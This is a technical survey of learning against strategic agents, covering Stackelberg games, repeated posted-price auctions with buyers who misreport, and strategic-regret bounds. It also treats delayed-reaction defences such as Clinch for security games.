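*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) shows that an agent who knows both players' payoffs can mislead a principal even if she doesn't try to infer his type and instead runs a no-regret algorithm on her own actions. Such an algorithm records what each action has earned and chooses the better ones more and more often. In the paper's example, the agent sees the principal's action before he replies.

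| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal plays Up** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Principal plays Down** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

Left is his best response to both of her actions. If he always plays it, she earns 0.3 from Up and 0.2 from Down, so she settles on Up and he gets 0.1. If he instead answers Up with Right, he lowers his own payoff by 0.05 each time and reduces her earnings from Up to 0.1. Down then looks better to her, so she settles on it and he gets 1 a round. He also loses less to this deception as time goes on, because he needs it only when she tries Up, which she does less and less often.

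Her algorithm has not malfunctioned. Write $f(x)$ for his reply to her action $x$. As long as he sticks to this rule, each of her actions has a fixed average payoff, and she faces an ordinary bandit problem. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that her average earnings approach

$$\max_x u(x, f(x)) = 0.2,$$

and they do. The Stackelberg value, however, is

$$\max_x u(x, \mathrm{BR}(x)) = 0.3.$$

The guarantee compares her earnings with the best she could have done given the replies he actually made. All her data on Up come from rounds in which he played Right, so she has no evidence that Up could earn her 0.3. Her regret on the data is sublinear, but her strategic regret grows by 0.1 every round.

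*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a no-regret learner in a stationary environment converges to a best response, so a leader can steer a learning follower to the Stackelberg outcome by holding her commitment fixed. Here the agent is in effect the one who commits. He holds his reply rule fixed, and the principal converges to a best response to it, even though she still moves first in every round.

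Yu and Chen give a simple procedure for finding the agent's best rule. He starts with the pair of actions that gives him the highest payoff, here Down and Left. He plans to play his part of the pair if she plays hers, and to answer each of her other actions with whatever is worst for her. If she would then prefer her action in the pair, he keeps this rule. Otherwise he tries the pair with the next highest payoff. In their simulation of a game with five actions per player and random payoffs, this procedure raised his average payoff by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure comes from a single game, so it shows only that the gain can be large.

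### What the agent has to know

The models usually assume a very well-informed agent. The agent in Haghtalab and colleagues' model knows the principal's learning policy, her payoffs, and the probabilities of his own future payoffs. Yu and Chen study an agent who doesn't know these payoffs at first but sees a noisy record of hers as well as his own. He can still learn the best manipulation. If she uses one of the two learning algorithms they consider, the number of rounds in which he fails to play that manipulation grows only logarithmically in $T$.

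They conclude that an agent who sees only his own payoffs cannot manipulate her and should simply best-respond, because he cannot tell which replies hurt her. That seems too strong, because her choices also reveal something about her payoffs. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the agent knows nothing about her payoffs at first and learns about them by trying different lies. For example, he can pretend to prefer Left whatever she does. She then commits to her best action against Left, so he learns what that action is. By varying the lie, he can find the best one after a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size of her payoff table.

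This requires a principal who responds optimally to every new pretence and doesn't realise that one agent is behind them all. Chen and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where a user can open many accounts. An agent with a single identity may not be able to try a second pretence. For example, once a buyer has bought at 0.5 from a seller who sets prices by bisection, he can't pretend that the good is worth only 0.30 to him.

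The buyer can manipulate the seller without knowing her costs or how many questions she plans to ask, as long as he realises that saying no lowers the price.

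## Patience: why discounting decides whether learning is possible

A refusal lowers later prices, but it costs the buyer something today. If the buyer in the bisection example expects the relationship to continue indefinitely, posing as someone with a valuation of 0.30 is worth

$$-0.3 + 0.5\gamma + \frac{0.5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}$$

to him. The first term is the 30 cents he gives up in the first round, which count in full. The second is the 50 cents that he gains one round later. The third adds up the 50 cents that he gains in every round from the fifth on. The first of these is four rounds away and gets weight $\gamma^4$, and the weights from there on sum to $\gamma^4/(1-\gamma)$. The total is negative when $\gamma$ is small and becomes positive at about 0.49.

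More modest lies pay at lower discount factors.

| Lie | Price he ends up paying | Pays if $\gamma$ is above about |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 0.75, otherwise honest | 0.71875 | 0.24 |
| Refuses 0.5, otherwise honest | 0.46875 | 0.40 |
| Answers as a 0.30 buyer throughout | 0.28125 | 0.49 |

So this buyer responds honestly to bisection only if he values tomorrow less than a quarter as much as today. A seller who wants to learn from more patient buyers needs a different policy.

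### Strategic regret

Amin and colleagues began the search for such policies in 2013 with a model of repeated posted prices. The seller announces a pricing algorithm, and the buyer plays his best strategy against it. In each round, the buyer learns his valuation $v_t$, the seller posts a price $p_t$ without seeing $v_t$, and the buyer buys ($a_t = 1$) or declines ($a_t = 0$). The valuations come from a distribution that the buyer knows and the seller doesn't.

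They measure her performance by strategic regret,

$$T\,p^*\Pr(v \ge p^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t\right],$$

where $p^*$ is the single price that would earn her the most from an honest buyer. If his valuation is fixed at $v$, the first term is simply $Tv$. A good algorithm must keep this quantity small for every distribution of valuations, but only against a buyer who pursues his own gain.

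Ordinary regret would be useless here, as in Yu and Chen's example, because if a buyer refuses every price above 5 cents, 5 cents looks like the best price in hindsight. Policy regret has the same problem, since this buyer would have refused higher prices under any policy.

### Lowering the price slowly

Amin and colleagues' algorithm for a fixed valuation starts at a price of 1 dollar. The seller multiplies the price by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1 after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. They prove that the buyer's best strategy is to refuse for a while and then buy in every remaining round.

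When he stops refusing depends on his patience. By waiting one more round at price $p$, he gives up $v - p$ now and saves $(1-\beta)p$ in every later round. In a long game he therefore buys as soon as

$$v - p \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\beta)\,p.$$

For a game of a million rounds, they recommend a $\beta$ that cuts the price by about a tenth of a percent after each refusal. A buyer with a valuation of 80 cents and a discount factor of 0.9 then refuses 233 times and settles at 79.2 cents. The seller's regret is about 7,900 dollars, compared with 519,000 dollars under bisection, when he posed as a buyer with a valuation of 30 cents. If his discount factor is 0.99, he holds out for 72.8 cents and her regret is about 72,500 dollars. In general, her regret is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$, where $T_\gamma$ is the sum of his discount weights over the game. In a long game, $T_\gamma$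 is close to the discounted horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Why no algorithm works against a buyer who does not discount

Amin and colleagues also prove that every pricing algorithm has, for some valuation, a strategic regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t = \frac{T_\gamma}{12},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight the buyer gives to round $t$. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, a survey of the field, give the same bound. If the buyer doesn't discount, every weight is 1 and the bound is $T/12$, so regret is linear. Over a million rounds, the seller loses at least 83,000 dollars. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is only 83 cents.

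The proof reduces the whole relationship to a single sale.

1. Consider one sale in which the seller asks the buyer for his valuation and has set the terms so that honesty is his best policy and he never expects to lose by taking part. He might value the item at 25 or at 50 cents. Suppose she collects $r$ dollars on average from the 25-cent buyer. That buyer must receive the item with probability at least $4r$, or he would be paying more than it is worth to him. The 50-cent buyer could pretend to be him, and would then get at least $2r$ worth of goods for $r$. Honesty must therefore leave the 50-cent buyer a gain of at least $r$, so she falls short of his valuation by at least that much. She falls short of the other buyer's by $0.25 - r$. The two shortfalls add up to at least 25 cents, so one of them is at least 12.5 cents.

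2. Now take any algorithm for the repeated game and turn it into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for his valuation and works out how a buyer with that valuation would play against the algorithm over all $T$ rounds. She picks one round at random, with probability $\gamma_t/T_\gamma$ for round $t$, and carries out whatever happened in it. The buyer's average gain from this sale is his discounted gain from the repeated game divided by $T_\gamma$. A false report would amount to playing the repeated game as another type would, which can't beat his own best strategy. He therefore reports honestly, and the first step applies. For some valuation, the seller's shortfalls, weighted by his discount factors, add up to at least $T_\gamma/8$.

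3. Her regret counts every round in full. Since no weight exceeds 1, removing the weights can only increase the total if each round's shortfall is positive or zero. A shortfall is negative only if he pays more than his valuation, which he would do only in return for bargains later on. Those later bargains cost her even more once every round counts in full, so the inequality still holds.

(This gives one eighth. Amin and colleagues split the cases in the first step less tightly and get one twelfth.)

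A seller can easily collect information about a buyer, but using it is difficult. If she drew her prices at random every day, the buyer would answer honestly, because nothing he did could change the prices, and she would soon know his valuations well. But if she then used that knowledge to set prices, he would have had a reason to lie from the start.

### Repeating a refused price

For impatient buyers, $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$ is far above $T_\gamma/12$, which left plenty of room for improvement. In *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Mehryar Mohri and Andrés Muñoz Medina showed that part of the regret came from lowering the price step by step. With $n$ steps between 1 dollar and 50 cents, the buyer may refuse up to $n$ times, and the first price he accepts will typically be about $1/n$ too low for the rest of the game. The total regret, roughly $n + T/n$, is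 smallest when $n$ is about $\sqrt{T}$. They prove that even with an honest buyer, any policy of this kind has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{T-\sqrt{T}}$ for some valuation, or about 250 dollars over a million rounds.

A modified version of Kleinberg and Leighton's fast search penalizes lying. Whenever the buyer refuses a price, the seller keeps offering it until he has refused it $r$ times, and only then lowers it.

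To see when this deters him, suppose she offers $p$, which is below his valuation $v$. Let $\delta_l$ be the most by which the price could later fall below $p$, and $\delta_r$ the amount by which it will rise if he buys. If he refuses, he gets nothing for $r$ rounds and at most $v - p + \delta_l$ in each round after that. If he buys, he gets $v - p$ now. He could then refuse the next price, $p + \delta_r$, for $r$ rounds, and after that he would never have to pay more than $p + \delta_r$. So he refuses only if

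$$(v-p) + \frac{\gamma^{r+1}}{1-\gamma}(v-p-\delta_r) \;<\; \frac{\gamma^{r}}{1-\gamma}(v-p+\delta_l),$$

which rearranges to

$$v-p \;<\; \frac{\gamma^r(\delta_l+\gamma\,\delta_r)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $r$ grows. For the first question in the bisection example, $v - p$ is 30 cents, $\delta_l$ is at most 50 cents and $\delta_r$ is 25 cents. Repeating the price is then certain to deter the lie with $r = 3$ if $\gamma$ is 0.5, $r = 31$ if it is 0.9, and $r = 550$ if it is 0.99.

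A buyer who values the item at 51 cents might still refuse a price of 50, since he gives up only a cent each time. But the repetition ensures that anyone who lies values the item at only slightly more than the price he refused, so the seller loses little by believing him. Even a small error adds up in a long game, which is why Mohri and Muñoz Medina let $r$ grow with the logarithm of $T$. For a million rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$, about 131 repetitions are enough. Their bound then limits the seller's regret to about 645 dollars for our 80-cent buyer, compared with 7,900 when she lowers the price slowly. In general, the bound is of order $T_\gamma \log T \log\log T$, an exponential improvement in how regret depends on $T$.

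In simulations, their algorithm also did far better than the slow one, even when the seller didn't know the discount factor and set $r$ to $\log T$. But the simulated buyers could only pick a false valuation and stick to it, so these runs didn't test more elaborate lies.

### When the seller does not know how long the buyer will stay

The seller must know $T$ to choose $r$ this way, but an ad exchange rarely knows how long an advertiser will stay. Alexey Drutsa studied policies that don't require knowing $T$ in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*. He found that repeating refused prices is no longer enough if the seller follows the consistency rule, under which she never again goes above a price that she has lowered after a refusal.

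Suppose the seller's first price is 50 cents and the buyer's valuation is 50.1. If he buys, all later prices will be at least 50, so he can gain at most a tenth of a cent per round. If he refuses often enough, the price drops for good. However many refusals she requires, some valuation is close enough to 50 cents to make refusing worthwhile, and she then loses at least the gap between that valuation and 50 cents in every round. If she knew $T$, she could make this gap shrink as the game gets longer, but without it the gap is fixed and her regret is linear. Drutsa proves this for a wide class of consistent policies and for any discounting.

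His solution is to let her change her mind. An algorithm he calls PRRFES runs in phases:

1. Starting from the last price the buyer accepted, the seller raises the price in equal steps until he refuses.
2. She repeats the refused price until he has refused it $r$ times.
3. She charges the last accepted price for a while, during which his decisions have no effect on later prices.
4. She starts the next phase from that price with a much smaller step, and may go above the price he refused.

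As the step shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, the third stage lengthens from 2 rounds to 4, 16, 256 and so on. A lie therefore gets him a low price only for a limited time.

The deterrent is also easier to work out. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the refused price $p$ and the last accepted one, below which the price can never fall. He refuses a price he can afford only if

$$v - p < \frac{\gamma^r}{1-\gamma}(v-p+\delta).$$

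If all the rounds after the penalty together weigh no more than half as much as the current round, this implies $v - p < \delta$. She can then infer from a refusal that his valuation is less than $\delta$ above the refused price, whether or not he is lying. This takes 8 repetitions if $\gamma$ is 0.75 and 72 if it is 0.95, regardless of the length of the game.

For a fixed discount factor, the seller's regret is of order $\log\log T$, and Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no better rate is possible even with a myopic buyer. For our 80-cent buyer with $\gamma = 0.9$, Drutsa's bound on her regret over a million rounds is about 172 dollars. She still has to know an upper limit on his discount factor.

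Drutsa also constructed a version in which the price never falls. It achieves the same rate if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, but it has linear regret against a myopic buyer. The seller counts on a forward-looking buyer to refuse prices below his valuation, because buying would raise the price, and to accept the same price once his decisions no longer affect later prices. A myopic buyer refuses only when the price is above his valuation, and the seller then never lowers it. So the seller can lose a great deal by overestimating a buyer's foresight as well as by underestimating it.

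*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes the dependence on $T$ by giving the buyer two options instead of one price. He can have the item for certain, or pay less for a slightly smaller chance of getting it (or for a slightly worse service). If he refuses a posted price, the seller loses the whole sale, but with a menu she sells most of the item whichever option he picks. She also learns from his choice which half of the remaining range his valuation is in. She offers each menu for many rounds, and if he switches options during that time, she never sells to him again. Few sellers could make that threat believable without a way to commit to it.

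| Policy | Seller must know | Regret is at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the price slowly (Amin and colleagues) | $T$ | $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$ |
| Fast search, repeating refused prices (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | $T$ and a limit on $\gamma$ | $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ |
| Repeat refused prices, then revise them (Drutsa) | A limit on $\gamma$ | $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\log\log T$ |
| Two-item menus (Zuo) | $\gamma$ | $T_\gamma$ |

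Zuo shows that the lower bound of order $T_\gamma$ applies to menus too, so the last row can be improved by at most a constant factor. Haghtalab and colleagues take another approach, in which the seller delays her reactions. This also works in many games other than pricing.

### Is the seller really more patient?

All of these guarantees need a buyer whose discounted horizon is much shorter than the game. If the two sides are equally patient, the seller can do no better than repeat one price based on her prior beliefs, a well-known result that Zuo cites. Amin and colleagues defend the short-horizon assumption with the example of retargeting, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have just looked at its products, an opportunity that quickly loses its value. The assumption also suits a large platform such as eBay, which runs auctions continuously while a typical buyer takes part in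 only a few.

Ordinary interest rates, however, produce very little discounting from one round to the next. Suppose a buyer makes a purchase every day and values a dollar next year at 91 cents today, which corresponds to a 10% interest rate. His daily discount factor is about 0.99974, and his discounted horizon is more than ten years. Drutsa's deterrent works only if $\gamma^r$ is less than $1-\gamma$, so the seller would have to repeat each refused price for about 87 years. More frequent trade doesn't help, because it pushes the discount factor per round even closer to 1.

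A per-round discount factor such as 0.9 therefore needs some other explanation if rounds are short. Zuo points out that a buyer who really was that impatient would gladly borrow 1 dollar from the seller and promise her an enormous repayment at the end. Over 100 rounds, it could be almost 34,000 dollars. (Zuo excludes such loans by letting the buyer leave whenever he likes.)

The risk of departure is a more natural explanation. A buyer who has a 10% chance of leaving after each round should use a discount factor of 0.9 even if he is perfectly patient. But when he leaves, the seller loses his business, so her horizon with him is just as short. The risk makes her the more patient party only if the decision-maker leaves a buyer whose valuation stays the same. For example, a purchasing manager who expects to change jobs within a year has little reason to give up bargains for his successor's sake,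 while the seller will still be dealing with the same company.

Present bias, the tendency to give today extra weight over all later dates, helps the seller less than one might expect. Suppose a buyer counts everything after today at half its value but treats all later rounds alike. Posing as a 0.30 buyer costs him 30 cents and brings him what he counts as 25 cents in the second round and in every round from the fifth on, so he would lie in any game of five rounds or more. Drutsa makes a related point about discount weights such as $1/(t(t+1))$, which fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The buyer becomes more patient as the game goes on, so no fixed number of repetitions satisfies Drutsa's condition in every round.

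The assumption that buyers are less patient than the seller is least plausible for large buyers. Nedelec and colleagues describe companies that buy advertising space on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. They call the difference in patience "artificial" and conclude that none of the mechanisms they survey can enforce truthful bidding in online advertising. A government that buys medicines for its health service may be in a similar position, since it will probably outlast the supplier's patent, although the minister in charge may have a shorter horizon.

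### Valuations that change

A buyer's valuation may also depend on the day and the item. For valuations drawn at random from a fixed distribution, Amin and colleagues proposed alternating between testing and earning. The seller first offers each price on a list a set number of times, then charges the one that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second stage, because his answers there don't affect later prices. The tests must be long enough to give good estimates and to make lying throughout them expensive.

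Nedelec and colleagues explain a simpler scheme from 2014 by counting the lies that can pay. The seller posts random prices for the first $\alpha T$ rounds, computes a price from the answers and charges it from then on. Since the prices are random, most lies cost the buyer a noticeable amount. His gains come only after the first stage, when they carry less weight. If he lies $L$ times, the lies can be worthwhile only if

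$$L \le \frac{2\log(8\alpha T)}{\log(1/\gamma)}.$$

With a million rounds, 10,000 of them for testing, and $\gamma = 0.9$, at most 214 of the buyer's answers are false. The seller can tolerate that many by splitting the data into groups, estimating the best price from each group and taking the median of the estimates, because most groups will contain no false answers. Her regret is of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T/\log(1/\gamma)}$.

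Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, allow valuations to follow any sequence. Several buyers return repeatedly, and before each sale everyone sees the context, a description of the item or buyer. The seller tries to do as well as the best fixed formula that sets the price as a weighted sum of the context's features plus a constant. In their example of manipulation, a bakery underbids for milk for several days so that the dairy will lower its price.

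Each buyer submits a sealed bid before seeing the price. The seller uses the bid for learning only with a small probability $\rho$, which she decides by a private random draw. With probability $\varepsilon$ she also replaces her usual price with a random one. If a buyer misstates his valuation by $x$, the random price will sometimes fall between his bid and his valuation, and he will miss a good purchase or make a bad one. This costs him about $\varepsilon x^2/2$ on average. The most he can gain later is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and only if she uses that bid. Apart from rounding, he therefore keeps his misstatement small enough that

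$$\frac{\varepsilon x^2}{2} \le \frac{2\rho\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

She can get bids as close to the truth as she likes by making $\rho$ small. Huh and Kandasamy prove that her strategic regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T} + \varepsilon T$ in every Nash equilibrium among the buyers, for fixed $\varepsilon$ and a known limit on the discount factors. Most earlier results for contextual pricing with strategic buyers assumed that contexts and valuations came from a fixed distribution.

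The guarantee is a long way from practical use. With the constants in the proof, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller would learn from about one bid in 18 million. The term $\varepsilon T$ also grows linearly with $T$, and reducing $\varepsilon$ makes the computation much slower. The paper shows that this trade-off is unavoidable because, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm that prices by such formulas can achieve sublinear regret, even when bids are honest.

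Changing valuations cost the seller revenue even when buyers don't manipulate. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, study this case and measure regret against a seller who extracts each buyer's full valuation. If the context is always the same and the valuation moves by a total of $V$ over the game, the seller's regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{TV}$, and their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that. A total drift of 1 dollar over a million rounds gives $\sqrt{TV} = 1{,}000$, whereas $\log\log T$ is less than 3. Drift also makes lies harder to punish, because a bakery that refuses a price it accepted last week may be trying to get a lower price or may be selling less bread.

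## Reacting slowly so that manipulation does not pay

A buyer who refuses a price he can afford hopes for lower prices later. A seller can discourage him by making him lose more when he refuses, for instance by repeating the price, or by delaying any price cut that his refusal brings. Haghtalab and colleagues (*Operations Research*) show that a long enough delay limits manipulation in any repeated game with an agent who discounts future rewards, whatever the agent's goal.

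### How long to wait

Suppose the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, and the principal ignores whatever he does in round $t$ until round $t+D$. Take any plan in which he departs from his best response in round $t$, and compare it with a plan that differs only in that he best-responds in that round. She makes the same offers until round $t+D$ either way, and he can answer them in the same way. After that, the change of plan can cost him at most 1 per round. Seen from round $t$, the most he can lose is

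$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the departure lowers his payoff today by more than $\varepsilon = \gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$, he would do better to drop it. So he always plays an $\varepsilon$-approximate best response.

The principal can choose $\varepsilon$ and work out how long to wait.

| Most he will give up today ($\varepsilon$) | Wait if $\gamma$ = 0.9 | Wait if $\gamma$ = 0.99 |
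|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 rounds | 917 rounds |
| 0.001 | 88 rounds | 1,146 rounds |

The wait depends heavily on the agent's patience but only mildly on the accuracy the principal wants. In general, a wait of $T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds is enough, where $T_\gamma$ now stands for the discounted horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The buyer with a valuation of 80 cents gave up 30 cents when he refused a price of 50, and gained 50 cents in most later rounds. If his discount factor is 0.9 and the seller waits 66 rounds before reacting, those later gains together are worth less than half a cent to him when he refuses.

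The principal doesn't have to work out how the agent might try to mislead her. She doesn't even need to face the same agent throughout, as long as everyone she meets discounts at this rate. Haghtalab and colleagues justify the discounting by supposing that the agent may leave after any round and that another from the same population then replaces him. (They give the probability of leaving as $\gamma$, but the model needs $1-\gamma$.)

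### Learning from answers that are slightly wrong

Even with delay, the agent may give a false answer when doing so lowers his payoff by less than $\varepsilon$, and the principal has to assume that he will whenever it hurts her. She therefore needs a learning method that tolerates small errors. How much these errors hurt her depends on the game.

In some games, a nearly optimal reply by the agent gives the principal nearly the same payoff as his best response would. Haghtalab and colleagues call these small differences pointwise errors. Consider a buyer whose valuation varies at random from day to day. If he gives up at most 1 cent, he answers a price of 60 cents as an honest buyer would answer some price between 59 and 61. If demand changes smoothly with price, the seller's estimate of her average revenue at 60 cents is only slightly off, and she can allow for this by widening her margin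 of error.

In other games, the agent makes bounded-region errors: his answers are exactly right except near the borders between his best-response regions, where a wrong answer can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the agent plays Right if the principal plays Up less than half the time. If she plays Up with probability $p$, the wrong reply lowers his payoff by $|1-2p|$, so with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 he can answer wrongly only when $p$ is between 0.495 and 0.505. If she commits to $p$ = 0.499, she expects to earn 2.499 but gets only 0.499 if he plays Left. She should therefore stay clear of the border. At $p$ = 0.49, the wrong reply would lower his payoff by 0.02, so he plays Right and she earns 2.49, only 0.01 less than the Stackelberg value.

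A search also has to allow for error. Haghtalab and colleagues use a version of bisection for a buyer with a fixed valuation, in which the seller discards only a quarter of the remaining range after each answer instead of half. If he buys at 50 cents when his valuation could be anything up to a dollar, she concludes that it is at least 25 cents. This holds even if he is willing to lose up to 25 cents to mislead her. Her first question therefore needs a delay of only 36 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once the range is 1 cent wide, she can tolerate an error of only a quarter of a cent and has to wait 79 rounds.

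### Parallel copies and batches

A principal can add a delay to any learning policy by running $D$ separate copies of it in turn. The first copy makes the offers in rounds 1, $D+1$, $2D+1$ and so on, and the second in rounds 2, $D+2$, $2D+2$ and so on. Each copy learns only from the answers to its own offers, so an answer cannot affect any offer made fewer than $D$ rounds later.

This is simple but wasteful, because every copy learns the same things from scratch. If a search takes 20 questions, 66 copies take 1,320. If one copy has regret $R(T)$ after $T$ rounds, then $D$ copies sharing those rounds have total regret of about $D \cdot R(T/D)$. For a policy whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the total grows like $\sqrt{DT}$, so a delay of 100 rounds multiplies regret by 10. For a policy with logarithmic regret, the same delay multiplies it by nearly 100.

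Alternatively, the principal can work in batches, fixing all her offers for the next $B$ rounds and revising them only when the batch is over. But an action in the last round of a batch can still change the offer in the next round. Haghtalab and colleagues prevent this by having two copies of the policy take alternate batches, which at most doubles the regret. The principal can also learn from only the first answer in each batch and use the remaining rounds for whatever offer currently looks best, so she loses less by waiting as her estimate improves.

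### Clinch

The method's main application is security games with $n$ targets. Earlier algorithms for these games relied on precise answers near the borders of the attacker's best-response regions, where a forward-looking attacker is most likely to answer falsely.

Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm, Clinch, does not need to map the borders. They call a defence conservative if it guards only targets that the attacker would be willing to attack, since guarding any other target achieves nothing. They prove that exactly one conservative defence is best for the defender, and that it also leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff. This holds even if the two sides value the targets quite differently, because extra protection for an attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender can therefore search for the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

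Each attack brings the defender closer to the best defence, which keeps the attacker's payoff as low as possible. Suppose she guards a target 40% of the time and he attacks it. The best defence must guard that target at least 40% of the time, because otherwise he could earn more by attacking it than he earns now.

In an example search, one guard protects three targets, A, B and C, worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5 to the attacker when unguarded. The defender doesn't know these values. She starts with no minimum for any target and always divides the unassigned part of the guard's time equally.

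| Question | Guarding of A, B, C (%) | He attacks | Known minimums (%) | Still unassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | A | 33, 0, 0 | 67 |
| 2 | 56, 22, 22 | B | 33, 22, 0 | 44 |
| 3 | 48, 37, 15 | A | 48, 22, 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 58, 32, 10 | B | 48, 32, 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 55, 39, 7 | B | 48, 39, 0 | 13 |
| 6 | 53, 43, 4 | C | 48, 39, 4 | 9 |

The best defence in this example splits the guards' time 53%, 41% and 6% across the three targets. With three targets, each question cuts the unassigned time by a third, so it falls below 1% after 12 questions. With ten targets, each question cuts it by a tenth, and reaching the same level takes 44 questions. The general version of the method handles more complicated limits on the guards by asking about the centre of the region of defences that are still possible.

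An attacker willing to give up $\varepsilon$ may choose a target that isn't quite his best. In this example, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to at most 2 percentage points of guarding, so the defender subtracts 2 points from every minimum she infers. At the end of the search, the attacker is nearly indifferent between the guarded targets. The defender picks the one where an attack would hurt her least and guards it slightly less, so that he clearly prefers it.

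Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the best earlier algorithm, and no algorithm can do better. Clinch needs on the order of $n^2L$ questions, instead of $n^3L$, to find the best defence exactly rather than to a chosen accuracy, where $L$ is again the number of binary digits in the payoffs.

Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker can always do best by making the defender's learning useless. Their theorem is compatible with this result because their attacker counts only what he earns after the defender has settled on a defence. In their two-target example, he pretends that A is worth 1 to him when it is worth 3. If the defender guards A 60% of the time and B 40%, he has to attack B to keep up the pretence, which earns him 0.6 less than attacking A would. The lie would later earn him an extra 0.75 a round, but with a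 discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 66 rounds, all those later gains together are worth less than 0.01 to him.

In the full policy, the defender makes one query, then plays her best estimate while she waits, ignoring any attacks during the wait. She begins with rough accuracy and short waits, and repeatedly halves the error she allows. With each halving, the waits get longer but her regret per waiting round also roughly halves, so most of the regret from waiting comes early. Her total regret is of order $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The discounted horizon $T_\gamma$ adds to the regret from learning here instead of multiplying it.

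### When the principal does not know the discount factor

The principal needs an upper bound on $\gamma$ to choose a delay. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated a defender who underestimated $\gamma$, and her regret grew linearly.

Their solution is to run about $\log T$ copies of Clinch with different delays. One copy makes its queries in every second round, another in every fourth, another in every eighth, and so on. The attacker may manipulate the responses to the fast copies, but copies that are slow enough get reliable responses. The defender can't tell which copies are slow enough. Each copy keeps a range of defences that could still be the best one. The defender starts with the slowest copy's range and adds the ranges of faster copies one at a time, for as long as all the ranges overlap. She then picks a defence from the overlap. The ranges of the reliable copies always overlap, because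 they all contain the true best defence. Her choice therefore lies within the range of the fastest reliable copy, even if the attacker has manipulated a faster one.

Not knowing $\gamma$ multiplies her regret by about $\log T$, and it isn't known whether this extra factor is avoidable. In simulations, this version always had sublinear regret. It also did well against attackers with hyperbolic discounting, where the weight on future payoffs falls steeply at first and then levels off. The simulations covered only a restricted class of strategies.

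### Other games

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the same approach to three other problems. In the table, $m$ is the number of the principal's actions in a general game, $V$ measures the size of the region that contains her best commitment, and $d$ is the number of features in a classification problem.

| Problem | Kind of error | Regret is at most of order (ignoring most logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
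| Security games | Near borders | $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$ |
| Pricing with random valuations | Pointwise | $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$ |
| General games with finitely many actions | Near borders | $T_\gamma$ times ($\sqrt{m}/V$ plus a polynomial in the numbers of actions) |
| Strategic classification | Pointwise | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ |

In the pricing problem, the seller tries a list of prices in rotation and drops a price once it is clearly worse than another. Because of the delay, a bad price stays on the list for about $D$ rounds too long. She keeps rotating during that time, so if ten prices remain, she charges the bad one only about $D/10$ extra times. Adding this up over $K$ prices gives an extra loss of about $D \log K$, which doesn't grow with $\sqrt{T}$.

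General games are harder. The principal starts by sampling commitments at random, as in the method of Letchford and colleagues, so her regret is large if the best region is small. She then searches within each region while keeping away from its borders. If the agent's reply to her final choice is not what she expected, she discards that choice and tries the next best.

In strategic classification, the principal scores people on their features, and people can spend effort or money to change those features and get a better score. A long-lived agent might be a tutoring school that prepares students for an exam every year. Haghtalab and colleagues run parallel copies of an existing method. Because that method already has regret of order $T^{3/4}$, the delay multiplies regret by only $T_\gamma^{1/4}$. A discounted horizon of 100 rounds makes regret about three times as large.

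### Private types and hidden actions

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a principal who, unlike the principals in all of these games, can't see what the agent does. Imagine a manager who assigns a job to the same contractor every week. His circumstances change from week to week and determine which jobs suit him. She announces how she will choose a job based on what he reports, he reports his circumstances (truthfully or not), and she assigns a job. He then decides how hard to work, but she sees only how much she earned. At the start she doesn't know either side's payoffs, how likely each set of circumstances is, the contractor's discount factor or how long the relationship will last.

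The contractor can mislead her through both his reports and his effort, and the delay limits both. If she ignores what happens in a round for the next $\ell$ rounds, neither a false report nor a poor choice of action can cost him more than

$$\frac{2B\gamma^\ell}{1-\gamma},$$

where payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$. This is the earlier bound adjusted for the wider range of payoffs. While she waits, she can either repeat her last set of rules or assign jobs at random whatever he reports.

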